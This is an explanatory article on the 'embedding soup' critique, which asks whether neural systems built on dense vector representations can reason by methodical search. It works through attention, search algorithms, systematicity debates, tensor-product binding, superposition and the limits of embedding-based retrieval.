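# The "embedding soup" critique: can systems built on dense learned representations still reason by methodical search?

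## What are dense embeddings, and what is methodical search?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network has learned to use to represent a word, an image, a board position or some other item. Language models, image generators and game-playing networks all process information in this form. Older AI programs worked with separate symbols and could go through the alternatives in a problem one by one, in an order that a person could follow and check. According to the "embedding soup" critique, systems that represent knowledge as long lists of numbers have lost that ability.

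The "embedding soup" critique involves three questions that can have different answers: whether learned systems can solve problems that call for search, whether they search while solving them, and whether anyone can read the steps. A network might solve a maze puzzle from something like memory, without searching, or it might search in a form that nobody can read. Telling these cases apart requires fairly exact definitions of embeddings and search.

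### From words and boards to vectors

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words such as "cious" or "ing", and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model has a table with one column of numbers, or vector, for each vocabulary entry, and it looks up column *v* for token number *v* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). It then adds a second vector that represents the token's place in the sequence, because otherwise it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

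The table can be big. The system in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used about 37,000 tokens with 512 numbers each, or about 19 million numbers in total. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with all the network's other weights. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes the procedure for a network that labels images. The network processes millions of pictures with known contents, and whenever an output is wrong, training moves the weights up or down by amounts that depend on how much each one affects the output.

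Chess positions become dense vectors in a slightly different way. One common scheme stacks twelve 8-by-8 grids, one for each kind of piece in each colour, and puts a 1 wherever that piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. Each of the resulting 768 numbers has a clear meaning, such as whether a white rook is on a1. The network's first layer then multiplies these numbers by learned weights and combines the results. From there on, the position is a dense vector, in which most entries are nonzero and no single entry has to represent the rook.

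A layer turns one vector into another. The simplest useful kind multiplies the vector by a grid of weights, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second grid. In the 2017 system, this step expanded each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then reduced it back to 512. Without the zeroing, any stack of such layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication.

That 2017 system was the first transformer, the design behind most current language models. It keeps one vector per token through every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each vector as a running total. Every layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back, and that result stays unless a later layer removes it. The vectors range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a large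 model from 2020, has 96 layers.

The step just described treats each token on its own. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Take the sentence "Anna gave Ben her key", at the point where a layer updates the vector for "her". From that vector the layer computes a query, and from each token it may draw on, a key and a value; all of these are vectors too. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and sums the products to get a score. With *q* for the query, *k* for a key and *d* for their length, the weight on token *t* is

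exp(*q*·*k*ₜ/√*d*) / Σᵤ exp(*q*·*k*ᵤ/√*d*),

which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Say the scaled scores are 2 for "Anna", 1 for "Ben" and 0 for "gave", leaving out "her" itself. The shares come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer mixes the three value vectors in those proportions and adds the result, after one more multiplication, to the vector for "her", which now carries something about Anna. It also carries a little about Ben. Attention blends, and nothing in the formula forces a choice.

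After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

### Distributed codes and symbols

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986) compares two ways a network can represent things. In a local code, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed code, a pattern over many units stands for one thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

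The distributed code is useful because it generalises automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees, and because the pattern for gorillas is similar, the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections change the connections from the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes tied to the features specific to chimpanzees. In a local code, learning about chimpanzees would not have changed the estimate for gorillas without a further process.

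Because many patterns share each connection, an inactive pattern such as "gorilla" is not stored in any one place, though the connections can recreate it. The network also has trouble holding "chimpanzee" and "onion" at once if they are alternative patterns over the same units. Hinton and colleagues addressed this by giving each role its own group of units, with one for the animal and another for the food it likes.

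A symbolic program is built to keep its symbols distinct. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) describe symbols as physical patterns that can occur as parts of larger expressions, and an expression stays the same until some process explicitly changes it. Brooks shows how little a symbol contains with a program that holds "every cat is a mammal" and "Fluffy is a cat". The program will conclude that Fluffy is a mammal, and it will do so just as well if "cat" becomes g0537 and "mammal" becomes g0083, because it only checks whether two symbols are the same. So g0537 is no closer to the symbol for "dog" than to the symbol for "Tuesday", and a fact about cats carries over to dogs only if the program has a rule for it. But the check for sameness is exact, and search relies heavily on that, because a program can avoid trying a position twice only if it recognises that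 the position is the same.

The contrast is not absolute. Hinton and colleagues saw distributed codes as one way of building symbolic schemes in parallel hardware, not as an alternative to them. A language model also takes in and produces discrete tokens, with vectors only in between.

### Search and its parts

Newell and Simon also gave the classic account of problem solving as search. In their account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. *Uninformed Search*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, gives the simple example of opening a combination lock. You try a combination, and if the lock stays shut, you try another.

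A *state* is a situation the solver could be in, and an *operator* is a rule that turns one state into another. In the 8-puzzle, where eight tiles slide around a 3-by-3 tray, a state is an arrangement of the tiles, and the operators move the blank space left, right, up or down. A *goal test* checks whether a state solves the problem. The *frontier* is the set of paths the solver has generated but not yet extended.

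artint.info's *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, a page from an online AI textbook, joins these parts in a loop. Put the start on the frontier. Take a path off the frontier and test whether it ends at a goal; if it does, return it. If not, extend it by every operator that applies, put the longer paths on the frontier and go round again. An empty frontier means that there is no solution left to find. The loop leaves open only which path to take off next, and that choice is the search strategy.

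The table compares breadth-first and depth-first search on a small graph with six one-way edges: S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and D→G. S is the start, G is the goal, and E is a dead end. Breadth-first search keeps its frontier as a queue and always takes the oldest path, while depth-first search keeps a stack and takes the newest. The table shows the last state of each path in the frontier, starting with the path to be taken next. Both methods take A before B.

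| Step | Breadth-first visits | Queue afterwards | Depth-first visits | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A, B | S | A, B |
| 2 | A | B, C | A | C, B |
| 3 | B | C, D | C | E, B |
| 4 | C | D, E | E (dead end) | B |
| 5 | D | E, G | B | D |
| 6 | E (dead end) | G | D | G |
| 7 | G (goal) | empty | G (goal) | empty |

Both methods return the path S→B→D→G after seven visits. Depth-first search backtracks after step 4 because E leads nowhere, and returns to B, the only alternative still on the stack. The number of visits depends partly on luck. If both methods took B before A, depth-first search would reach G on its fourth visit and breadth-first search on its sixth.

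Depth-first and breadth-first search differ greatly in how much they store. *Uninformed Search Strategies*, from *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, explains that depth-first search stores the current path and the untried neighbours along it. With ten options at every state and a path six steps long, that is at most 54 paths besides the current one. Breadth-first search stores at least 100,000 paths at the same depth. However, breadth-first search always finds a solution if there is one, and the same textbook adds that this solution will have the fewest possible edges.

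Neither record detects repeated states. If C also had an edge back to A, and the program tried it before C→E, depth-first search would alternate between A and C forever and never take B off the stack. Repeats waste work even without loops. A 10-by-10 grid in which every edge runs right or down has 100 points but 48,620 routes from corner to corner, and a program that doesn't detect when two routes reach the same point will repeat the search from there for each route. The usual fix is to keep a list of the states already visited.

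### Five criteria for methodical search

The example gives five things to look for in any system that might be searching.

1. It holds distinct alternatives. A and B are separate entries; a solver that had merged them into an average could not go back to B when A failed.
2. It generates successors by rule. From A the only legal step is to C, and a jump from A to G would be a mistake, even though G is the goal.
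3. It evaluates what it generates. Here the evaluation is a yes-or-no goal test. In chess it is usually an estimate of how good a position is.
4. It keeps a record of what it has tried and what remains. When E fails, B is still on the stack.
5. Its next choice depends on the result. Move the goal to E, and depth-first search stops at its fourth visit. A system that went on to B, D and G regardless would be reciting a sequence.

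A solver can search without the record. For example, it could start from S every time, flip a coin to choose A or B, and follow that path to its end. This is search, because the solver generates paths, tests them and stops when it succeeds, but without the record it isn't methodical. Lacking the record does little harm on this graph, since the chance of missing G five times in a row is 1 in 32.

Overlooking branches does more harm on deeper problems. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) consider a solver that explores a tree with two branches at every fork, *d* levels deep, with *m* goals among its endpoints. At each fork, the solver considers both branches with probability *q* and otherwise overlooks one. Its chance of finding a goal is then 1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*. This formula treats the goals as independent, which neighbouring endpoints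 would not be. With ten goals and *q* = 0.9, success is almost certain at depth 5, about 77 per cent likely at depth 20 and about 6 per cent likely at depth 50. A solver can therefore appear perfect on shallow problems even though it sometimes overlooks branches.

Lu and colleagues define systematic exploration slightly differently, as a sequence of states that follows the problem's rules, contains nothing unnecessary, and reaches a goal. The five criteria don't require reaching a goal, because a search that exhausts a graph with no goal in it is as methodical as one that finds G. Including success in the definition would also make it harder to ask whether a system that succeeded was searching.

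A solver that already knows to turn towards B goes straight to G and never considers A. Newell and Simon saw this in chess, where programs of their day searched trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Because knowledge can replace search, a right answer from a trained network is not, on its own, evidence that the network searched.

### Four places where search can occur

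Training is itself a kind of search, over weights instead of solutions. Each state is a complete setting of the network's weights, evaluated by its error on the training examples. Training fits the five criteria poorly, since ordinary training follows a single path and keeps no list of alternatives to return to. It also ends before anyone poses a problem. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model for 100,000 steps in twelve hours, and translating a new sentence afterwards changed none of its weights. But a trained network can choose B immediately in graphs similar to those it was trained on. This is called amortisation, which means that the searching is done during training and the trained network gives the answer directly.

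Search might also happen within a single forward pass. The network would then have to represent A and B separately in its activation vectors, compute where each leads, and base its output on a comparison of the two. The number of layers limits how many of these steps can happen in sequence. Researchers can't identify the steps by inspecting the raw activations, so they use probes (small models trained to read information out of activations) and activation patching (swapping an activation to see whether the output changes).

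A third place where search can happen is the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer, and there the search can be visible. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) proposes a written format that spells out the current state, the goal checks and every backtrack from a dead end. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example, in which the task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. The search starts with 2×5=10, which leaves 3 and 10, and these give 13 or 7. It returns to the start and tries 2×3=6, which leads to 11 or 1. It then returns again, tries 2+3=5, and reaches 5+5=10. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a shorter notation, in which an EXPAND event takes a state off the frontier and checks it. Breadth-first and depth-first search use the same events, and only the order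 of the events shows which one is running. In all these formats, the text records the search, and the model can consult that record through attention. It may not do so, however, because a model could also produce a convincing transcript by imitation.

An ordinary program that calls the network can also do the search. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) applies this to a language model that carries out tasks on websites. Without search, the model takes one action after another, and an early wrong click is hard to correct. The added program treats the situation on the site as a state and each action as an operator, explores several lines, and backtracks from the bad ones. A programmer can read the code that manages the frontier and the backtracking, while the network suggests actions and evaluates the resulting states. Such a system can therefore find the right page even if the network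 does no searching of its own.

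## What does the critique say, and where does it come from?

"Embedding soup" is an informal label with no founding text and no known author. The objection behind it is older than the label. Researchers have argued versions of it since the neural-network revival of the 1980s, and put together, those versions come to five premises:

1. Methodical reasoning needs discrete parts that a system can take apart and recombine.
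2. Dense vectors blend those parts together.
3. A network does a fixed amount of work in each forward pass, and that is too little for search.
4. Its successes are therefore recall by similarity. It finds something like the problem in what it learned, and adapts the answer.
5. Whatever steps it does take, people cannot read them.

Few critics defend all five, and the premises don't all support the same conclusion.

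### What follows from what

There are two separate arguments that a network cannot search. The first is that search requires discrete alternatives and vectors blend them together, so a network has nothing to search over, however long it runs. The second is that a network can do only a limited amount of work in one pass. This argument would hold even if vectors kept every alternative separate, but it applies only within a single pass. A critic needs only one of these arguments, so anyone defending networks has to answer both.

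The "therefore" in the recall premise relies on an unstated assumption that a system which doesn't search must be remembering. An example from Newell and Simon casts doubt on this. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a program can subtract CX from both sides, subtract B, and divide by A − C. Newell and Simon treat this as a limiting case of search, a tree that never branches. But the program never compares alternatives, and it doesn't need to have been given a similar equation before. A network that learned a procedure like this would solve the equation without going through alternatives or recalling an answer.

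A system can search methodically even if people can't read its steps. A chess program whose source code is lost still searches exactly as before, though hardly anyone could follow its machine code. Our inability to read a network's steps is therefore no evidence that it isn't taking any.

| Conclusion | What it rests on | What would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| A network cannot search methodically, however long it runs | Search needs discrete parts (1), and vectors blend them (2) | A vector code that keeps the parts recoverable |
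| A network cannot search within one pass | Each pass does too little work (3) | Passes deep enough for the problem at hand |
| A network will fail on problems unlike its training data | It only recalls by similarity (4) | Success on new problems that similarity cannot explain |
| People cannot check a network's reasoning | Its steps are unreadable (5) | A reliable way to read the steps |

### The argument for discrete parts

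In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that any system with general intelligence would prove, on analysis, to be one that builds and modifies structures of discrete symbols. They also proposed that such a system solves problems by heuristic search, which means search guided by information about where solutions are likely to lie. They offered these as empirical hypotheses that could be false. Part of their evidence was that nobody had a specific rival theory, but by the late 1980s neural networks provided one.

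The best-known argument against connectionism came from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack it, because a person can learn any entry without learning the others. Real speakers have it, they argued, because the two sentences consist of the same parts in different places, and anyone who has the parts and the rule for combining them can understand both.

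They then made the same argument about thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must share parts too. They expected the same of animals, since it would be very odd to find one that could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger.

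To see why a network might be unable to have such parts, suppose it represents a belief as a set of active features. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates John-as-agent, Bill-as-agent, loves, hates, Mary-as-patient and Sally-as-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six features. They record that Mary is loved or hated, but not which. Adding a feature for every combination, such as "agent who loves Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

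The same confusion would ruin a search. Suppose a graph has the edges S→A, S→B, A→C and B→D, and a solver has partly explored two paths, S→A→C and S→B→D. If its memory records only that one path runs through A, one runs through B, one ends at C and one ends at D, that memory fits S→A→D and S→B→C equally well, though neither path exists. The most precise meaning one can give to "soup" is probably a representation that keeps all the items but loses the information about which go together.

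Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network can implement a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, and so can have all the structure they wanted. Blending therefore can't be a property of every network. Their point was about the human mind, and McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) puts it as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a symbolic system, they are no alternative to the symbolic theory. The second outcome is a defeat for a psychologist who wanted a new theory, but an engineer can welcome it, because a network that had learned to implement symbolic machinery could search with it.

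The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky thought there was a position between the two. He replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn were mistaken, and that distributed representations do have parts, although not the kind that symbols have. His method for building such parts, tensor product binding, multiplies a vector for a role by a vector for whatever fills it. In one of his examples, the difference between the representations of a can with coffee and a can without coffee represents coffee. The difference between a man with coffee and a man without gives a somewhat different representation of coffee. In Smolensky's account, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and the result can look, at a higher level, like rules applied in sequence, although the network's behaviour will typically deviate from those rules.

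Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that inference would be undermined if the parts of a representation changed meaning with context. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something slightly different each time, it is hard to see why the conclusion should follow. Saying that the meanings are similar doesn't help unless someone can specify what kind of similarity makes the inference valid.

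This objection seems much more damaging for long chains of reasoning than for short ones. Suppose a network with approximate parts gets each step right 99 times in 100, and nothing catches its mistakes. It will solve the turtle example almost every time, but a chain of 100 steps will be correct only about 37 per cent of the time. A network with no usable parts should fail at the turtle example too, at least when the animals are new to it. So the two views lead to different predictions, which researchers can test by making problems longer.

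Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of purely neural AI, doesn't blame embeddings. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he remarks that they look a lot like symbols, because each word often gets its own vector, just as ASCII gives each letter its own binary number. He thinks what's missing is algebra over the symbols, with variables, operations and bindings. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program binds y to 12 and gets 14, and it would do the same with any other number, even one unlike those it had handled before. If Marcus is right, any blending must happen after the embedding table, where each token still has its own column. Attention is the most likely source, because it can mix a lot of information from one token with a little from another.

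### Fixed work and recall

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can perform in a forward pass, and that number stays the same for harder puzzles and longer texts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used this fixed computation per token as an argument against language models as reasoners.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had also argued that an engineer can add memory to a Turing machine by giving it more tape, without changing the machine, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore what it computes. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote that the networks of the time could not deal with tree search and were virtually unable to do more than one thing at a time, essentially because they lacked the architecture for an adequate short-term memory. A depth-first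 search needs such a memory to keep track of the branches it hasn't tried yet.

Minsky's complaint was about networks with very little built-in structure, and a modern language model is a different case. It can look back at everything it has written, so its text works a bit like extra memory, and it runs another forward pass for every token it writes. The fixed amount of work in each pass therefore limits a model that has to answer immediately much more than one that may write at length first.

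Critics who think that a network can't search usually attribute its many correct answers to recall. Walid Saba, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, illustrates this in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* (Communications of the ACM) with two agents that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One agent applies definitions of addition and multiplication. The other has learned from examples, and Saba compares its memory to a "fuzzy" hashtable, a lookup table that returns the nearest entry when the exact one is missing. Both can answer 21, but Saba says only the first will be right about every other expression and able to explain why.

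Others have made the same comparison. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2023) quotes, said that language models seemed to behave like "extremely flexible, fuzzy, compressed search engines". "Search" here means looking things up, which is close to the opposite of working through alternatives. He added that they failed terribly on fairly simple problems that need backtracking, unless their training contained something similar. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who has tested language models on planning problems, calls what they do "approximate retrieval".

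Saba draws the boldest conclusion of the three, that deep networks will never be able to plan, at any scale. He argues that planning requires a system to recognise that two things are the same object, and that networks can only judge how similar they are. His evidence includes a sliding-tile puzzle that GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, failed to solve in 2024. Two models failing a puzzle can't show that networks will never plan. The arithmetic example can't show it either, because Saba stipulates that the trained agent has stored examples, and the dispute is over whether training produces stored examples or a general procedure.

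Marcus had better evidence in NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon every time someone plays. Memorising a layout doesn't help, so the game is a fair test of whether a system can do more than recall. In a 2021 competition, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of three to one. However, the result covers only the networks entered that year, and it doesn't separate the advantage of using symbols from the advantage of a hand-written program that draws on its programmers' knowledge of the game.

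Recall is itself a useful part of thinking. It is part of how grandmasters manage with such small search trees, and Newell and Simon estimated that master-level chess might require about 50,000 stored patterns, each linked to suitable moves. When no stored pattern fits, a system that can also search slows down, while one that only recalls still returns the nearest match.

What counts as near depends on the purpose. In Minsky's example, two armchairs of identical shape are equally good for sitting in but may be very different for other purposes if one is much heavier or more fragile. A system might wrongly retrieve the heavier chair for someone who had to carry it upstairs. Storing more armchairs in its memory would not prevent this mistake unless the system had also learned which differences matter for which task.

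### Steps that people cannot read

Newell and Simon liked working with programs partly because programs were legible. A researcher could look inside one and relate its structure to its behaviour. If a theorem prover was overwhelmed by the number of branches, a researcher could discover this from a few runs and a look at the code, without building 100 copies to establish it statistically.

According to Saba, John McCarthy, who is usually credited with the term "artificial intelligence", predicted that methods such as neural networks might produce some kind of AI, but that even its designers would not understand how it worked. Saba's explanation, which comes closer than any of the other writers' to the image of a soup, is that a network distributes its input over tiny features that have no meaning for a person. Once the components are "crushed" in this way, he writes, they are lost, and nobody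 can explain the output in terms of them.

Saba argues that dense representations are unreadable because their parts are blended together, but a representation can be unreadable without being blended. A network might keep every part separate in a code that nobody has deciphered, and the right decoding method could then recover the parts. Saba's crushing metaphor implies that the parts are lost, but Saba does not test whether they are.

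Symbolic programs were not completely legible either. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can check one step of a search, but reading a search tree with a million branches would take nearly twelve days at one branch per second. In practice, people could read the rule that generated the tree and any part of the tree they chose to inspect, which is still far more than they can read in a network's raw weights.

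### Did AI lose something it once had?

Critics often present the move to learned representations as a loss, and they are partly right. Older programs did search methodically, in steps people could inspect. But a person had to formulate the problem first. A program for the 8-puzzle needs someone to type in the arrangement of the tiles and define the moves of the blank space. If it is given only a photograph of the puzzle, it has no state to start from, however good its search is.

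Newell and Simon acknowledged that how a system constructs its own problem space, and the moves that go with it, was "still very much on the frontier" of research. They illustrated the difficulty by asking whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program could try every arrangement, which would take an extremely long time. Or it could count the squares of each colour. The two missing corners have the same colour, but every domino covers one square of each colour, so a complete covering is impossible. This second solution needs hardly any search, but it depends on representing the problem in a new way, and Newell and Simon described the discovery of new representations as largely unexplored.

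Symbolic programs did worst on raw input. In 1976 Newell and Simon reported that programs with a complex perceptual "front end", such as scene recognisers and speech systems, were nowhere near human level. In 1990 Minsky asked why robots could assemble intricate machinery in factories but couldn't help with ordinary housework. He answered that factories are constrained, while the objects and activities of everyday life vary too much to define precisely. A rule that seems general in a toy domain needs more exceptions as the domain grows.

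One response was to write down the rules and the exceptions anyway. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to state common sense in a logical language, with entries such as "a daughter is a child" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile". Cyc now holds more than 25 million such statements, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* An inference engine can combine a few of them to derive that seeing your child would make you smile. But not all parents love their children, and people don't always smile at those they love. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics "is almost surely a bad idea".

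Even today's advocates of symbols accept much of this. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) write that a purely expert-driven approach is unlikely to succeed on data such as images unless it relies heavily on neural networks. They illustrate the scale of the problem with a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels, which is smaller than most icons on a screen but has 2²⁵⁶ possible forms, or about 10⁷⁷.

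So "lost" is only partly the right word. The most general AI systems no longer provide the assurance that comes with a readable search of a problem someone has already formalised, but anyone who wants that can still run the older kind of program, for example to search the 8-puzzle exhaustively. No older program could take a photograph or an ordinary request, turn it into a well-formed problem and then search it in a way people could follow, so the field never had that ability to lose.

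### The critique in 2026

Belle and Marcus give the critique its current form, and it is broader than the soup argument. They list six limits of purely neural models:

- They struggle with hierarchical or composite reasoning.
- They need a great deal of data.
- They don't easily take in expert knowledge.
- People cannot see how they reach an answer.
- They may produce outputs that violate hard constraints.
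- They degrade in conditions unlike their training.

The first, fourth and last items correspond to the old worries about discrete parts, legibility and recall. The others would matter even if networks searched flawlessly. The list doesn't mention that a network does a fixed amount of work per pass.

Belle and Marcus are also more cautious than Saba. They call the limits "perhaps fundamentally irreparable", and they describe neuro-symbolic AI, which combines networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, as likely necessary but not sufficient. Some of their evidence predates reasoning models. They refer three times to planning tests that Kambhampati and others published in 2022, although they also cite studies from 2025.

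A harder problem is deciding which systems count as neuro-symbolic. Belle and Marcus include a language model that runs code in an interpreter, though they note that this classification is debatable. If they are right, many of current AI's successes support their view, and few deployed systems are purely neural. But then we learn little from their claim about what the network itself can do, since a network that writes a correct search program has done much of the reasoning before the interpreter starts.

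The opposing view comes mostly from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In a 2019 essay, "The bitter lesson", he argued that researchers keep building human insights into their systems and keep losing to general methods that use more computation. The general methods he named were search and learning, which both improve as computation grows, although people often cite the essay in favour of ever larger networks. He was arguing against knowledge supplied by hand, as in Cyc, and not against search. He still held this view in 2025, when he told the reporter that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". LeCun also rejects symbols as the remedy, even though he accepts the argument from fixed work, and has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn.

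Most AI researchers seem to disagree with Sutton. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. Scientific American reports that "the vast majority said no" and that most thought a heavy dose of symbolic AI would be necessary, but it gives neither percentages nor the exact wording of the question. The survey is decent evidence of what the profession believed in 2025, but rather weak evidence about search, because human-level intelligence involves much more than working through alternatives. A member who thought that networks searched perfectly well but learned too slowly from experience would also have answered no.

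## Does a dense vector destroy the structure that reasoning needs?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of lovers and haters shows how a list of features can fail to record which parts belong together. Psychologists call the task of recording this the binding problem. Whether vectors can solve it is partly a question of arithmetic, which can be done by hand for a scene with two colours and two shapes.

### The binding problem in numbers

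Suppose a system represents red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), and square as (1, 0) and circle as (0, 1). It puts the colour before the shape, so a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). If it represents a scene by adding the vectors for its objects, a scene with these two objects is (1, 1, 1, 1). But a scene with a red circle and a blue square is also (1, 1, 1, 1). No later layer can tell the two scenes apart, because it would receive the same numbers for both.

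Smolensky's tensor products avoid this by multiplying vectors before adding them. Every entry of an object's colour vector multiplies every entry of its shape vector, producing a grid with a row for each colour entry and a column for each shape entry. The grid for the scene is the sum of the grids for its objects. Multiplying the vector for red by this grid shows which shape is red.

| Scene | Adding features | Tensor product (first row; second row) | Multiplying by red |
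|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0); (0, 1) | (1, 0), a square |
| Red circle, blue square | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1); (1, 0) | (0, 1), a circle |

These vectors are mostly zeros, with one number per colour, but the method also works with dense vectors. Let red be (0.6, 0.8) and blue (0.8, −0.6), so that both numbers help code both colours. The grid for the first scene is now (0.6, 0.8); (0.8, −0.6), and no single entry stands for anything. Multiplying by red still gives exactly (1, 0), so a representation can be completely dense without losing any information.

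The dense example works neatly because the two colour vectors are perpendicular. But similar colours should have similar vectors, since that similarity is what lets distributed codes generalise automatically, and it causes some blending. If red is (1, 0) and orange is (0.6, 0.8), querying a scene of a red square and an orange circle with "red" gives the square plus 0.6 of the circle. The scene vector still contains the information needed to separate them, because multiplying it by (1, −0.75) instead of by red cancels the orange part and gives the square alone. The blending therefore comes from reading the vector with the wrong query, and a trained network can learn a better one.

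Tensor products grow quickly. Binding two vectors of 512 numbers takes a grid of 262,144, and binding a third, for instance to record where each object is, takes about 134 million. In the 1990s Tony Plate proposed a compressed version, holographic reduced representations, which adds up the grid along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges, so the result is the same length as each input vector. With two colours and two shapes this compression loses too much, because a red square with a blue circle becomes (2, 0), and so do two red squares. With long random vectors, the collisions become noise spread thinly over all the entries. If *k* pairs share a vector of *n* numbers, a wrong answer typically scores around √(*k*/*n*), compared with 1 for the right one. For 10 pairs in 1,000 numbers that is 0.1, and a system that picks the nearest stored item will rarely go wrong. For 200 pairs it is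 about 0.45, and mistakes become common.

### More features than dimensions

Networks can also save space by representing more features than a vector has numbers, which researchers call superposition. A vector with 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, and a network can use each of these for a separate feature.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart. Suppose a network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first feature is active, the readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 become 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right even though the features outnumber the dimensions. If two features are active, each reads 0.5 and the third reads 0, so the network still identifies the correct features,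 but with weaker readings. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the vector is (0, 0), so the network can't distinguish this case from one with no active features.

Interference is therefore mainly harmful when many features are active at once. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04. Ten other active features disturb the reading of a feature by around 0.14, which is small enough not to matter, but 200 disturb it by around 0.6, which makes it hard to tell whether the feature is present. A vector for one word in one sentence can probably manage with far fewer than 200 active features, but a vector that had to hold every untried branch of a large search could not.

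Trained networks don't always store features as straight directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) collects evidence for and against the hypothesis that they do. The counterexamples include language models that represent the days of the week around a circle and a recurrent network that stored token positions in concentric layers. Finding a direction for one feature also doesn't prove that another feature has one. These exceptions make networks harder to interpret, but they don't show that anything is lost, because a circle distinguishes Monday from Tuesday just as well as two directions do.

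### What a single vector cannot do

Some losses are unavoidable. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2026) measured one in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They studied search engines that represent each query and each document as a single vector, with the document vectors computed in advance, and return the documents whose vectors have the highest dot product with the query's (multiply entry by entry, then add). Of the systems in use, these are probably the closest to the fuzzy lookup that critics have in mind.

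Take *n* documents, and suppose that a user might want any set of *k* of them. For each set there must be a query that scores every document in the set above every document outside it, by a margin of at least 2γ. If all vectors have length 1 and *d* entries, the number of possible sets cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)^*d*, which gives

*d* ≥ log(number of sets) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof uses the fact that any two different sets require opposite rankings of at least one pair of documents. For the first set, document *i* must outscore document *j* by at least 2γ, and for the second, the reverse. The difference between the two documents' scores must therefore change by at least 4γ from one query to the other. Two document vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so the queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius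 1 + γ. Dividing the volume of the large ball by the volume of a small one gives an upper bound on the number of queries, and hence of sets.

With a margin of γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, returning any two documents out of a million requires at least 12 numbers per vector. Returning any 100 requires at least 425, and any 1,000 at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, while most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000. These minimums depend heavily on the margin. An appendix to *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* notes that without one, about 2*k* numbers per vector are enough to return any *k* documents from a collection of any size, but only if the numbers have infinite precision.

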